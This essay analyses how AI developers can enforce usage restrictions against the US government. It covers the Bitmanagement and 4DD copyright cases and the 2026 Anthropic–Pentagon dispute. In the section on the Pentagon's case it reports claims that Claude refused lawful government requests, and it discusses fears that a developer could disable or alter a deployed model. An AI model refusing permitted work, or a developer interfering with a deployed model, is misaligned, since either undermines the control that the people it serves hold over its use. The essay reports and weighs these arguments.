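Bitmanagement then asked for $155.4 million, or $259 for each of the 600,000 copies it believed the Navy had made. But the Federal Circuit had told the trial court to base damages on how much the Navy used the program. The trial judge had to work out what licence the two sides would have negotiated in July 2013, when the infringement began.

The Navy's logs recorded only 224 users of the software in one year and 187 in the next. There were no logs for the first year, so the judge assumed another 224, for a total of 635. The Navy already held 38 licences, so the judge counted licences for the other 597 users at $200 each, or $119,400. The judge added 100 floating licences, which users share, at $350 each, or $35,000. The total award was $154,400, plus compensation for the delay in payment.

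The judge also found that the Navy would have had more bargaining power in the imagined negotiation. Bitmanagement's sales had fallen from about €736,000 in 2012 to €341,000 in 2013, and the Navy was one of its most important customers for the program. No other available product worked with the Navy's platform, which favoured Bitmanagement, but the judge noted that other viewers existed. A supplier's weak bargaining position therefore lowers its damages as well as its prices, so L is smallest for the suppliers that most need a court's help.

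Bitmanagement appealed and asked for $85,913,400, or $200 for each of 429,567 infringing copies. In January 2025 the Federal Circuit upheld the award of $154,400, about 36 cents a copy (*Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States*, 2025). The case had taken more than eight years (Wilson, *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, 2025).

Bitmanagement's award was limited partly by how the company argued its case. The trial judge was attracted to the idea that the Navy should pay for the convenience of having the program on nearly half a million computers, but Bitmanagement never estimated what that convenience was worth. It also declined to call a witness to rebut the government's expert. A supplier with a better-prepared claim might have won more.

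Even so, damages calculated this way are a poor deterrent. If a buyer caught exceeding its licence pays only the fee it should have paid at the start, and it expects to be caught half the time, it pays half price on average. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would pay no more than the original fee, apart from legal costs and interest. The office that made the copies may not bear the cost, because a general Treasury fund normally pays such judgments. This doesn't imply that the Navy cheated deliberately. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that both sides had been mistaken about whether Flexera worked with the program.

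### Money, but no order to stop

Bitmanagement could not have asked a court to order the Navy to delete the copies. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*, a copyright owner's only action against the government for infringement is a suit for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. Patry (2005), in *Willam Patry on U.S. government use of copyrighted works*, adds that the owner cannot get an injunction or attorney's fees. The law treats infringement by the government much like eminent domain, the power to take private land for public use and pay for it. The Federal Circuit has described what the government takes as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license".

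Section 1498 gives the government what the theory calls a residual right to copy, at a price a judge sets later. Suppose the Pentagon uses an air-gapped model for a forbidden purpose and the developer terminates the licence. If the Pentagon keeps running its copy, the developer can claim payment under copyright law for a licence it did not want to grant.

The developer also cannot get a court order against the company that hosts the model, because section 1498 covers contractors that act for the government with its authorisation or consent. The law firm Wiley's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026) describes how courts dismiss infringement suits against such contractors. But the protection applies only to infringement, so it does not cancel a host's promise to the developer to suspend a customer on request. The developer's contract with the host may therefore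 be more useful to it than its copyright.

The section does not cover claims that arise in a foreign country. In Bitmanagement's case, the judge excluded 21 copies on Navy computers overseas. A developer might face the same objection if the military ran its model at a base abroad.

A court would also find it harder to price use for a forbidden purpose than to price extra copies. Bitmanagement had sold its program per user, so the judge had prices to work from. Nobody sells permission to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic refused to grant it. A judge would have to imagine Anthropic as a willing seller, and might decide that the fee the government had already paid covered most of the value of that use. The award would cover only the developer's loss, leaving out the government's gain and any harm to people under surveillance.

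The developer would first have to show that copyright protects a model's weights, which is uncertain because an automated process produces them. It would also have to show that the forbidden use infringed that copyright and didn't just breach the contract.

### When the government counts its own copies

A more recent case, *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2026), involved far more money. In 2013 the Pentagon licensed TETRA, a program for connecting military and veterans' health records, from a company called 4DD. The licence covered 64 processor cores at $10,447 each and 50 users at $3,337 each, and allowed one backup copy. TETRA had a feature for monitoring copying, but enabling it would have created a security risk on government networks, so the government monitored its own compliance.

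The government's main contractor made thousands of unauthorised copies while adapting the program. When 4DD learned that something was wrong, it asked for payment for an estimated 68 extra cores. After a limited investigation, the two sides agreed on 168, and the government paid about $1.7 million. During those talks, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at a government test centre, and the government did not mention these copies to 4DD. 4DD found out about the deletions only after it sued. The trial court found that the government had exceeded its licence by 290,334 cores and 171,421 users.

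4DD sought more than $5 billion and won $12.7 million. The court separately ordered the government to pay about $1.1 million for destroying evidence. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit sent part of the award back for reconsideration because the trial judge had counted the project's later cancellation against 4DD, although nobody could have foreseen it in 2013. The company may therefore receive more, but the Federal Circuit also ruled out extra damages for wilful infringement, because section 1498 allows only compensation. *Software Makers* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in September that 4DD had asked for a rehearing, arguing that the prices in its actual licences should have decided the matter.

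In both cases, the supplier could not use its usual controls on a secure network, and the government took over the counting and did it badly. A developer with a model on a classified network faces the same constraint. 4DD's first estimate of the breach was too low by a factor of more than 4,000, so a supplier that detects a breach may still not know its size.

### Suing on the contract

A developer that has a contract with the government can sue for breach instead, without having to prove infringement. But it must state clearly what its claim is based on and how much it wants. Bloomberg Law's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026) reports that HealtheState, a medical software company, accused the government of misusing its product, but its contract claim failed because it offered "varied calculations and open-ended amounts". A developer that cannot see how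 an agency uses its model would also struggle to state a definite amount.

Most federal contracts also let the government terminate for convenience, that is, without alleging any fault. The supplier is entitled to payment for the work it has done and its reasonable costs of stopping, but not to the profit it expected on the remaining work. A government that dislikes a restriction can therefore end the contract cheaply, and a supplier that enforces one risks the remaining revenue. Termination does not excuse earlier breaches, though, or give the government a right to keep software whose licence has ended.

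Suppliers seldom have a matching right to walk away. Under the standard disputes clause, a contractor must keep performing until a board or court decides a claim that arises under the contract. A serious breach by the government may release the contractor from this duty, but agencies can use a broader version of the clause that extends the duty to breach claims, for example where national security is at stake. Rules that GSA adopted in 2018 for commercial software licences went further by barring a supplier from suspending or revoking the government's rights over an alleged breach unless the contract allowed it. The supplier had to file a claim and keep performing. Such a term can take away most of L even when the developer has a working off-switch.

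The government can also change the law while a contract is running. Under the sovereign acts doctrine, it owes no contract damages for what it does as a lawmaker, provided that the act is public and general. In the classic case, from 1925, a merchant had bought silk from the army. A government embargo on shipping silk by rail delayed the delivery, the price fell, and the Supreme Court refused compensation. A law that opened every AI company's products to all military uses might likewise leave a supplier without compensation when the government exceeds a usage restriction. The defence is weaker when the government is mainly releasing itself from its promises. In 1996 the Supreme Court rejected it after Congress withdrew accounting treatment that regulators had promised to savings institutions.

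Secrecy may be the most serious obstacle for a developer whose model runs on a classified network. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. When the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft in 1991, the contractors argued that the government had withheld secret technology they needed. The courts could not examine that argument safely, so in 2011 the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood, which meant that the contractors could not collect damages and the government could not recover the money it had already paid them. This approach favours whichever side already has the disputed property, which for an air-gapped model is the government.

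### Whose terms apply

All this applies only if the restriction became part of the contract, which depends on how the agency bought the product. Tillipman explains in Washington Technology that the regulation on commercial purchases limits an agency's power to add requirements that are not customary in the market. A supplier need not give the government broader rights than it gives other customers, and it can often charge extra for them. When an agency gets AI as an upgrade to existing software, the supplier's terms usually survive because changing them would mean renegotiating the whole agreement. The terms are less secure in purchases through the GSA schedule, since GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026 would have overridden suppliers' policies.

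Agencies could bargain harder in negotiated contracts, but they tend to avoid these for AI. In "other transactions", such as the Pentagon's 2025 AI agreements, an agency can ask for unrestricted use and a developer for bans on certain uses. The result depends on which of them needs the deal more.

In a case brought by a company called CiyaSoft, the government was bound by a licence that came with the software, even though the agency had never seen the terms. Those terms had to be consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Other suppliers may not get the same result, so *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses* recommends putting the licence into the contract itself.

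Tillipman is right that suppliers have long restricted what the government does with their products. Bitmanagement capped the number of users, and 4DD prohibited all but one backup copy. The Pentagon's rules on technical data accept similar limits. If a company develops a part entirely at its own expense, the Pentagon can generally use the drawings internally but can't give them to a rival to manufacture the part. If the company and the government both paid for the development, the Pentagon can usually use the data for any government purpose but can't let others exploit it commercially.

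These precedents give AI developers only limited support, because the restrictions in them mostly protect the supplier's sales. Unlike those restrictions, a ban on mass surveillance limits which missions the military may use the product for. A judge would find little in the software cases to show how much the government should owe for breaking such a ban.

### What a written restriction is still worth

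Written restrictions helped both software companies recover money from the government. 4DD received about $1.7 million without going to court, by pointing out that the government had exceeded its licence. Bitmanagement's award was small, but it would have received nothing if it had given the government unconditional permission to copy.

A supplier may also be able to act before there is a breach. Companies competing for a contract can protest against its proposed terms to the Government Accountability Office, which is Congress's auditor, or to the Court of Federal Claims. If an agency buying a commercial product demands rights that no commercial customer gets, a bidder could argue that the agency has broken the purchasing rules. The court can issue an injunction in a protest, which it can't do under section 1498. However, a protest has to come early, covers only the terms of the purchase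 and not later use, and is much harder to bring over an "other transaction". A company that already holds a contract can ask for a ruling on what a term means without claiming money. Such a ruling could settle, for instance, whether a ban on autonomous weapons covers targets that an officer approves in a few seconds.

Litigation can also expose misconduct. In *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA*, the Court of Federal Claims stated that officials infringed the copyright and "then tried to hide the infringement by destroying evidence". Officials may fear a finding like that more than a payment from the Treasury, and a developer that cares about surveillance may value it more than damages. But when the system is classified, public exposure is the benefit that the state secrets privilege is most likely to remove.

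In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and judges it flexible but "profoundly inadequate". She argues in *Washington Technology* that quick commercial purchases also leave the government without the audit rights and safeguards against lock-in that it needs for its own protection. If the government punishes companies for bargaining hard, she expects them to accept whatever terms it offers, which would leave fewer restrictions to enforce in court.

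## Anthropic and the Pentagon: how the contract terms broke down

Damages under US law are too small and too slow to make a government respect a usage restriction, so a developer has to rely mostly on its bargaining position. Anthropic's position looked strong at the start of 2026 because Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks and would take months to replace. But by early March, the Pentagon had given Anthropic an ultimatum over its two remaining usage bans, Anthropic had refused, and the department had ordered its staff to remove Claude.

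### How the two sides came to depend on each other

Both sides had made investments that would lose much of their value if they parted. Anthropic trained Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security users, which the military began using through Anthropic's partners in March 2025. The company also went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025 the Pentagon and GSA authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified work.

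On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each company was to develop AI agents for military use. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million on each agreement but did not commit to spending that much. Anthropic's agreement was for two years.

Claude reached classified networks separately, through Palantir, which built the model into the Maven Smart System, its software for combining intelligence and finding targets. A contract between Anthropic and Palantir set the terms for this use.

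In September 2026 Biddle described the paperwork that The Intercept had sued to obtain on the July agreements. All four companies had agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon. Officials could give them test data, briefings on missions and threats, and plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on their models' performance and likely risks and take part in simulated crises. Much of what each side learned would be of little use with another partner.

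The government redacted much of what would show how the deals changed. Later versions of the contracts add new work for the companies, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out a whole section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended agreement, and it had not yet released any equivalent documents on classified work by Anthropic, Google or xAI. Biddle quotes no usage restriction from Anthropic's papers, so it is unclear whether the July agreement contained the two bans or left them to the usage policy.

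Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later called it a mistake that the Pentagon "was solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts for classified work by early March 2026, but their models were not ready, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the commentator thezvi (2026), which relies partly on unnamed sources. Claude had less of a monopoly elsewhere in government, since a GPT-4 model had been available to US intelligence agencies on an air-gapped network since 2024.

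### The January memo

The Pentagon first asked for new terms in autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft language with Michael about the remaining two.

Hegseth's memo of 9 January made a compromise harder. He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads that phrase as covering a model's trained refusals and filters as well as its contract terms. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than using imperfectly aligned models, which don't fully behave as people intend.

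If the Pentagon had conceded to Anthropic after the memo, it would have contradicted the secretary's written policy, and Google, OpenAI and xAI could have asked for the same terms. In the deterrence condition, v is the value to the buyer of one forbidden use. The Pentagon was also protecting its freedom to buy from every supplier on its own terms, which was probably worth much more than v.

The talks eventually narrowed to a few phrases. Michael proposed a clause under which the department would ensure human oversight and keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". According to thezvi, Anthropic's lawyers thought this would let the Pentagon decide that no override was appropriate, so the buyer would have had the right to decide what the contract left open.

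According to thezvi, the Pentagon was willing late in the talks to drop most uses of the phrase, and Anthropic was newly willing to permit work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main US law on intelligence wiretaps. But the Pentagon insisted on using Claude to analyse large amounts of public and third-party data about Americans, and Anthropic refused. If this account is right, the two sides were close to agreement on weapons, and the talks failed because of surveillance.

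### The Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. A public quarrel over Claude's part in the raid began when an Anthropic executive raised the matter with a company that supplied the Pentagon's operational software. The district court's account of the quarrel doesn't name the operation.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leadership questioned the use of its technology while military operations were under way. He wrote that Anthropic's terms with the prime contractor "clearly permitted" the use, so he took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere even where its contract gave it no grounds to.

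Anthropic says it had no objection to the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon so before it took any action against the company, and the government does not dispute this. thezvi also reports that Anthropic had no problem with the raid.

Two courts have since described the episode differently. The district court found no evidence of whether the executive was worried about morality, legality or just Claude's ability to do the job, and it noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop the use. The majority in the federal appeals court in Washington described a dispute over whether the bans covered an overseas operation, which in its view left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. That account is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that the terms clearly allowed the use.

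A developer will ask contractors fewer questions if it expects the government to treat those questions as hostile, and asking fewer lowers its already small chance of detecting a breach.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government does not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

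The two threats, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude and to ban it, imply different views of how replaceable Claude was. The department would need to compel supply only if it couldn't easily buy elsewhere, and in that case a ban would hurt the department itself. Hegseth may not have decided how replaceable Claude was, or he may have wanted Anthropic to worry about both threats.

Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

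The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out. The talks still continued. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach an agreement.

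### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argues that elected officials, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the military acts within the law. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts set the legal limits. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The argument gets stronger as the military buys more models, because a commander planning a lawful operation might have to check it against several companies' policies.

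The department also feared hold-up by its supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would have given the company a residual right to decide in the middle of an operation, when the Pentagon would have had no time to find another tool. A ban without exceptions would have avoided this problem.

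Besides setting contract terms, Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which can also limit its use. The appeals court's majority pointed out that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon tests each model before installing it, but no test can cover every prompt. If Claude refused a lawful request during combat, the refusal could have the same effect as a veto by Anthropic, even if nobody at the company had wanted it.

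Michael went further and wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government stopped defending this claim in the district court after Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a deployed model. The government then argued that a future model might contain hidden changes, but the Pentagon decides whether to install future models. The proposed real-time call is better evidence for the department's fear, although the court found nothing else in the record suggesting that Anthropic wanted a role in operational decisions.

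### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to lethal autonomous warfare was largely technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude's training and testing suggested it could not yet do this reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. In a 15 January email, he wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations.

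A manufacturer that knows its product's faults has good reason to say what the product is unfit for. But this supports a warning as much as a ban, because the Pentagon could decide to accept the risk. The argument will also weaken as models improve. Anthropic's best reply is that the people a faulty weapon might kill have not accepted that risk.

The objection to mass surveillance would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, explains that intelligence agencies can already analyse commercially available databases about Americans. One of his examples is a search for everyone who went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. The work of searching these records used to limit how many people an agency could study. A language model removes much of that limit without any change in the law. Amodei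 also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

One weakness of this ban is that "mass surveillance" is not a standard term in American law, so the Pentagon could reasonably ask who would decide what it covered. A narrower ban, for example on combining purchased location data with other records about Americans, would have left less to interpretation. But the Pentagon might have found that ban harder to accept, because it would have explicitly prohibited something the department apparently wanted to do.

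Anthropic denied that its limits amounted to a veto. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A company trying to exploit its customer's dependence would be more likely to make leaving difficult.

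Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, doubts that the companies' red lines exclude much. She told Biddle that Anthropic and OpenAI announced them long after signing contracts that mention "autonomous systems". Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, through Maven, was generating proposed targets in the US campaign against Iran. Anthropic's terms seem to have allowed this as long as people decided whether to strike. How much this differs from the forbidden use depends on how carefully an officer reviews each target, which Anthropic cannot observe.

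### Removing Claude

The military kept using Claude after the break. According to Biddle, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This was consistent with the phase-out, since Hegseth had announced that Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

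On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Palantir work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". The Pentagon therefore missed its deadline, but it seems to have replaced Claude in its most important system well before then.

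Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Many civilian offices were probably using Claude as a general assistant, but in Maven it was one part of a larger system, and the Pentagon had to test any replacement before relying on it.

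In the remarks Vincent reports, Michael said that the migration had "been great", that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was far faster than either. He didn't say how much the migration cost, and as the Pentagon's chief negotiator in the dispute, he had reason to present the result favourably. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude, because the official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build agents.

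Contractors bore some of the cost. Trade associations told the district court that their members had lost contracts and might have to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Officials deciding whether to drop a supplier may give little weight to costs that other companies bear, so their decision may reflect only part of the total cost of switching.

The department may not have cut all ties with Anthropic. According to news reports that the district court cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos in April. Mythos is a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for cyber defence.

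### Why dependence did not protect the terms

The two bans never met the deterrence condition. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so p was close to zero. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know. Anthropic had not accused the Pentagon of breaking either ban, but it would have had little chance of detecting a violation.

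The Pentagon's dependence on Claude should still have made it reluctant to lose its supplier. How much it stood to lose depended on how suddenly the supply would end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon loses 10 for each month without a model, needs six months to arrange a replacement, and loses another 15 in migrating to it. It would then lose 75 in a sudden cut-off, but only 15 if the old copy kept running until the replacement was ready. If it valued freedom from the bans at 40, it would accept the bans when facing a sudden cut-off but change supplier if it could leave gradually.

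The Pentagon could phase out Claude gradually because Anthropic had no way to shut down a deployed model. Anthropic could have demanded that the military stop using Claude, but Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would then have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Amodei did not want a sudden cut-off either, and said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations". Anthropic therefore gave up its strongest threat, though it probably could not have carried it out.

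The Pentagon could also turn to three of Anthropic's rivals, with which it had working relationships through agreements made in July 2025. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting.

However, simple hold-up doesn't explain the timing. A buyer that wants to exploit a supplier should wait until a replacement is ready, but the Pentagon issued its ultimatum while Claude was still its only option on classified networks. The January memo's deadline may have hurried the Pentagon, but it still had until July. The district court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government. If so, some of their gains from the break were unrelated to the contract, and a higher switching cost might not have stopped them.

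### Why Anthropic refused

The credibility condition applies to a developer that has detected a breach, but a developer deciding whether to delete a restriction faces much the same comparison. It should refuse only if the harm it avoids (H) exceeds the revenue it gives up (r) plus the cost of retaliation (G). The ceiling on Anthropic's July agreement works out to $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures, if they stood in full, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

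Even $2 billion would be twenty times the yearly value of the agreement. Because Anthropic was suing over the measures, it had reason to estimate its losses on the high side, and on 26 February it could not be sure that Hegseth would carry out his threat or that the courts would allow it. But if Anthropic saw even a one-in-four chance of losing $2 billion, its expected loss was $500 million. On these figures, it should have refused only if it valued the two bans at more than $500 million.

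Anthropic's reputation may explain part of the difference. After the break, a user boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's US store, and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, as Tillipman describes. If employees of rival companies felt this strongly, Anthropic would probably have upset many of its own by giving way. But more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

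The public support for Anthropic does not show that it expected to profit by refusing, because the support came after its decision and the company could not have known how large it would be. Anthropic said in court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That is consistent with its conduct over the previous months, when it kept negotiating the wording of the two bans but would not remove them to keep the contract or avoid the threatened penalties.

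Anthropic could achieve only a limited amount by refusing, though. In the worked example, H included the damage that a forbidden use would do. If a rival will supply a model for the same use, refusing does not prevent that damage, and the developer avoids only its own part in it. The Pentagon had already demanded that its other suppliers accept all lawful uses. Anthropic could keep the two bans in its own terms, but they would not restrict how the Pentagon used the models that replaced Claude.

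## Government pressure outside the contract, and what the courts allowed

Losing the Pentagon as a direct customer would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The government also took measures that threatened far larger sums, because they affected other federal agencies and every company that sells to the military. In the credibility condition, such losses make up the retaliation term G. Two courts have since ruled on the measures and disagreed about how much of this pressure the law allows.

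### The measures and their legal basis

Before Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of other work. It is unclear whether the act could force a company to supply a product on terms it has never offered. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so neither court had to decide that question.

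The government instead took four steps between 27 February and 3 March 2026. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on three of them in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the fourth in September.

| Measure | Legal basis | Reach | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel supply | Defense Production Act | Anthropic would have had to supply Claude without its restrictions | Hegseth did not carry it out |
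| President's order to stop using Anthropic's products | The president cited no statute | Every federal agency, permanently, with six months' grace for heavy users | Lin blocked it |
| Ban on contractors' dealings | None, as the government later conceded | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| First designation as a supply-chain risk | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
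| Second designation as a supply-chain risk | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Contracts and subcontracts for the Pentagon's information technology | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The ban on contractors' dealings went furthest. Hegseth announced on X that companies doing business with the military could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Google, which has a Pentagon agreement, from selling Claude to anyone through its cloud. The government's lawyers later asked Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant it literally, since he had no power to issue such an order. But the Pentagon never withdrew the order, and several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. An order with no legal basis can therefore drive business away from a supplier until a court strikes it down. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon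 could also have enforced the ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

The two designations are narrower. As MeriTalk explains, the one that survived stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, but not in their other work.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. In 2010, Congress passed the provision that became § 3252 out of concern that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The provision covers only national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law that gives similar powers to the heads of other agencies as well. A company challenging an exclusion under § 4713 must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

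The government also used its export powers against Anthropic that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic did not challenge this order in either court case, and the order may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI also limited the release of a new model at the government's request around then, which suggests a wider policy on advanced models. Still, the order shows that the government can withhold a developer's most advanced models from all its customers for nearly three weeks. A supplier thinking of refusing a contract term has to consider that officials might use this power to retaliate, and that it might never be able to prove their motive.

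### What Judge Lin decided

Lin ruled on 27 August that the president's order, the contractor ban and the § 3252 designation were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term privately. Lin found little evidence of that. The two usage bans had been in place for two years, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic in that time. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute had reached the press, and he announced it the day after Amodei's public statement. Michael did not write the four-page risk assessment until the next working day.

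The government's lawyers said that the Pentagon would worry about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as an admission that Anthropic would have been designated even if it had signed. That inference seems weaker than her others, because Hegseth had threatened the designation only if Anthropic rejected his ultimatum.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access a model after delivery and so interfere with military operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its lawyers argued instead, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), that such models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware. Lin pointed to the Pentagon's own tests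 and its control over which versions it installs. An audit of the Claude models already in use had apparently found nothing malicious, since the government did not claim otherwise.

That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers. Section 3252 concerns "an adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open arguments over contract terms. She reasoned that the statute would set hardly any limit if the Pentagon could apply the label to any company it found too difficult to trust.

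She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the power. Hegseth had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to congressional committees did not discuss them. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

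Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon stop using Claude and lets the government end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The government can also suspend or debar a supplier through the ordinary procedures, which give the supplier protections that § 3252 does not. In terms of the credibility condition, the ruling allows the government to impose r, the developer's lost revenue from government purchases, but removes most of G.

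Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's operational problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in critical missions. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, which Lin allowed it to do. It is a much weaker reason to ban every contractor from doing business with Anthropic, and the government didn't try to defend that ban.

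### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Under § 4713, a supply-chain risk exists if "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The majority held that a person can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. A developer that openly trains a model to decline certain tasks can therefore count as a risk, even if it sincerely believes the refusals make the model safer.

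The wording gives both sides some support. Only one item on the list mentions malice, and the statute applies to "any person", whereas § 3252 requires an adversary. But courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list by looking at the items before it, and items such as sabotage and malicious code suggest an enemy. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress had other threats in mind.

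Anthropic's main technical defence was that it could not interfere with a model after delivery. This did not persuade Katsas at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he told the lawyers to forget about a "kill switch in real time", because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

The Pentagon could in theory protect itself from unwanted changes by keeping the version it had tested and refusing new ones. The majority answered that a model without updates would be "trapped in amber" while newer models overtook it. To stay current, the Pentagon has to install each new version, and Anthropic decides how to train it. Anthropic would therefore keep its influence for as long as the Pentagon wanted up-to-date models, even without a kill switch.

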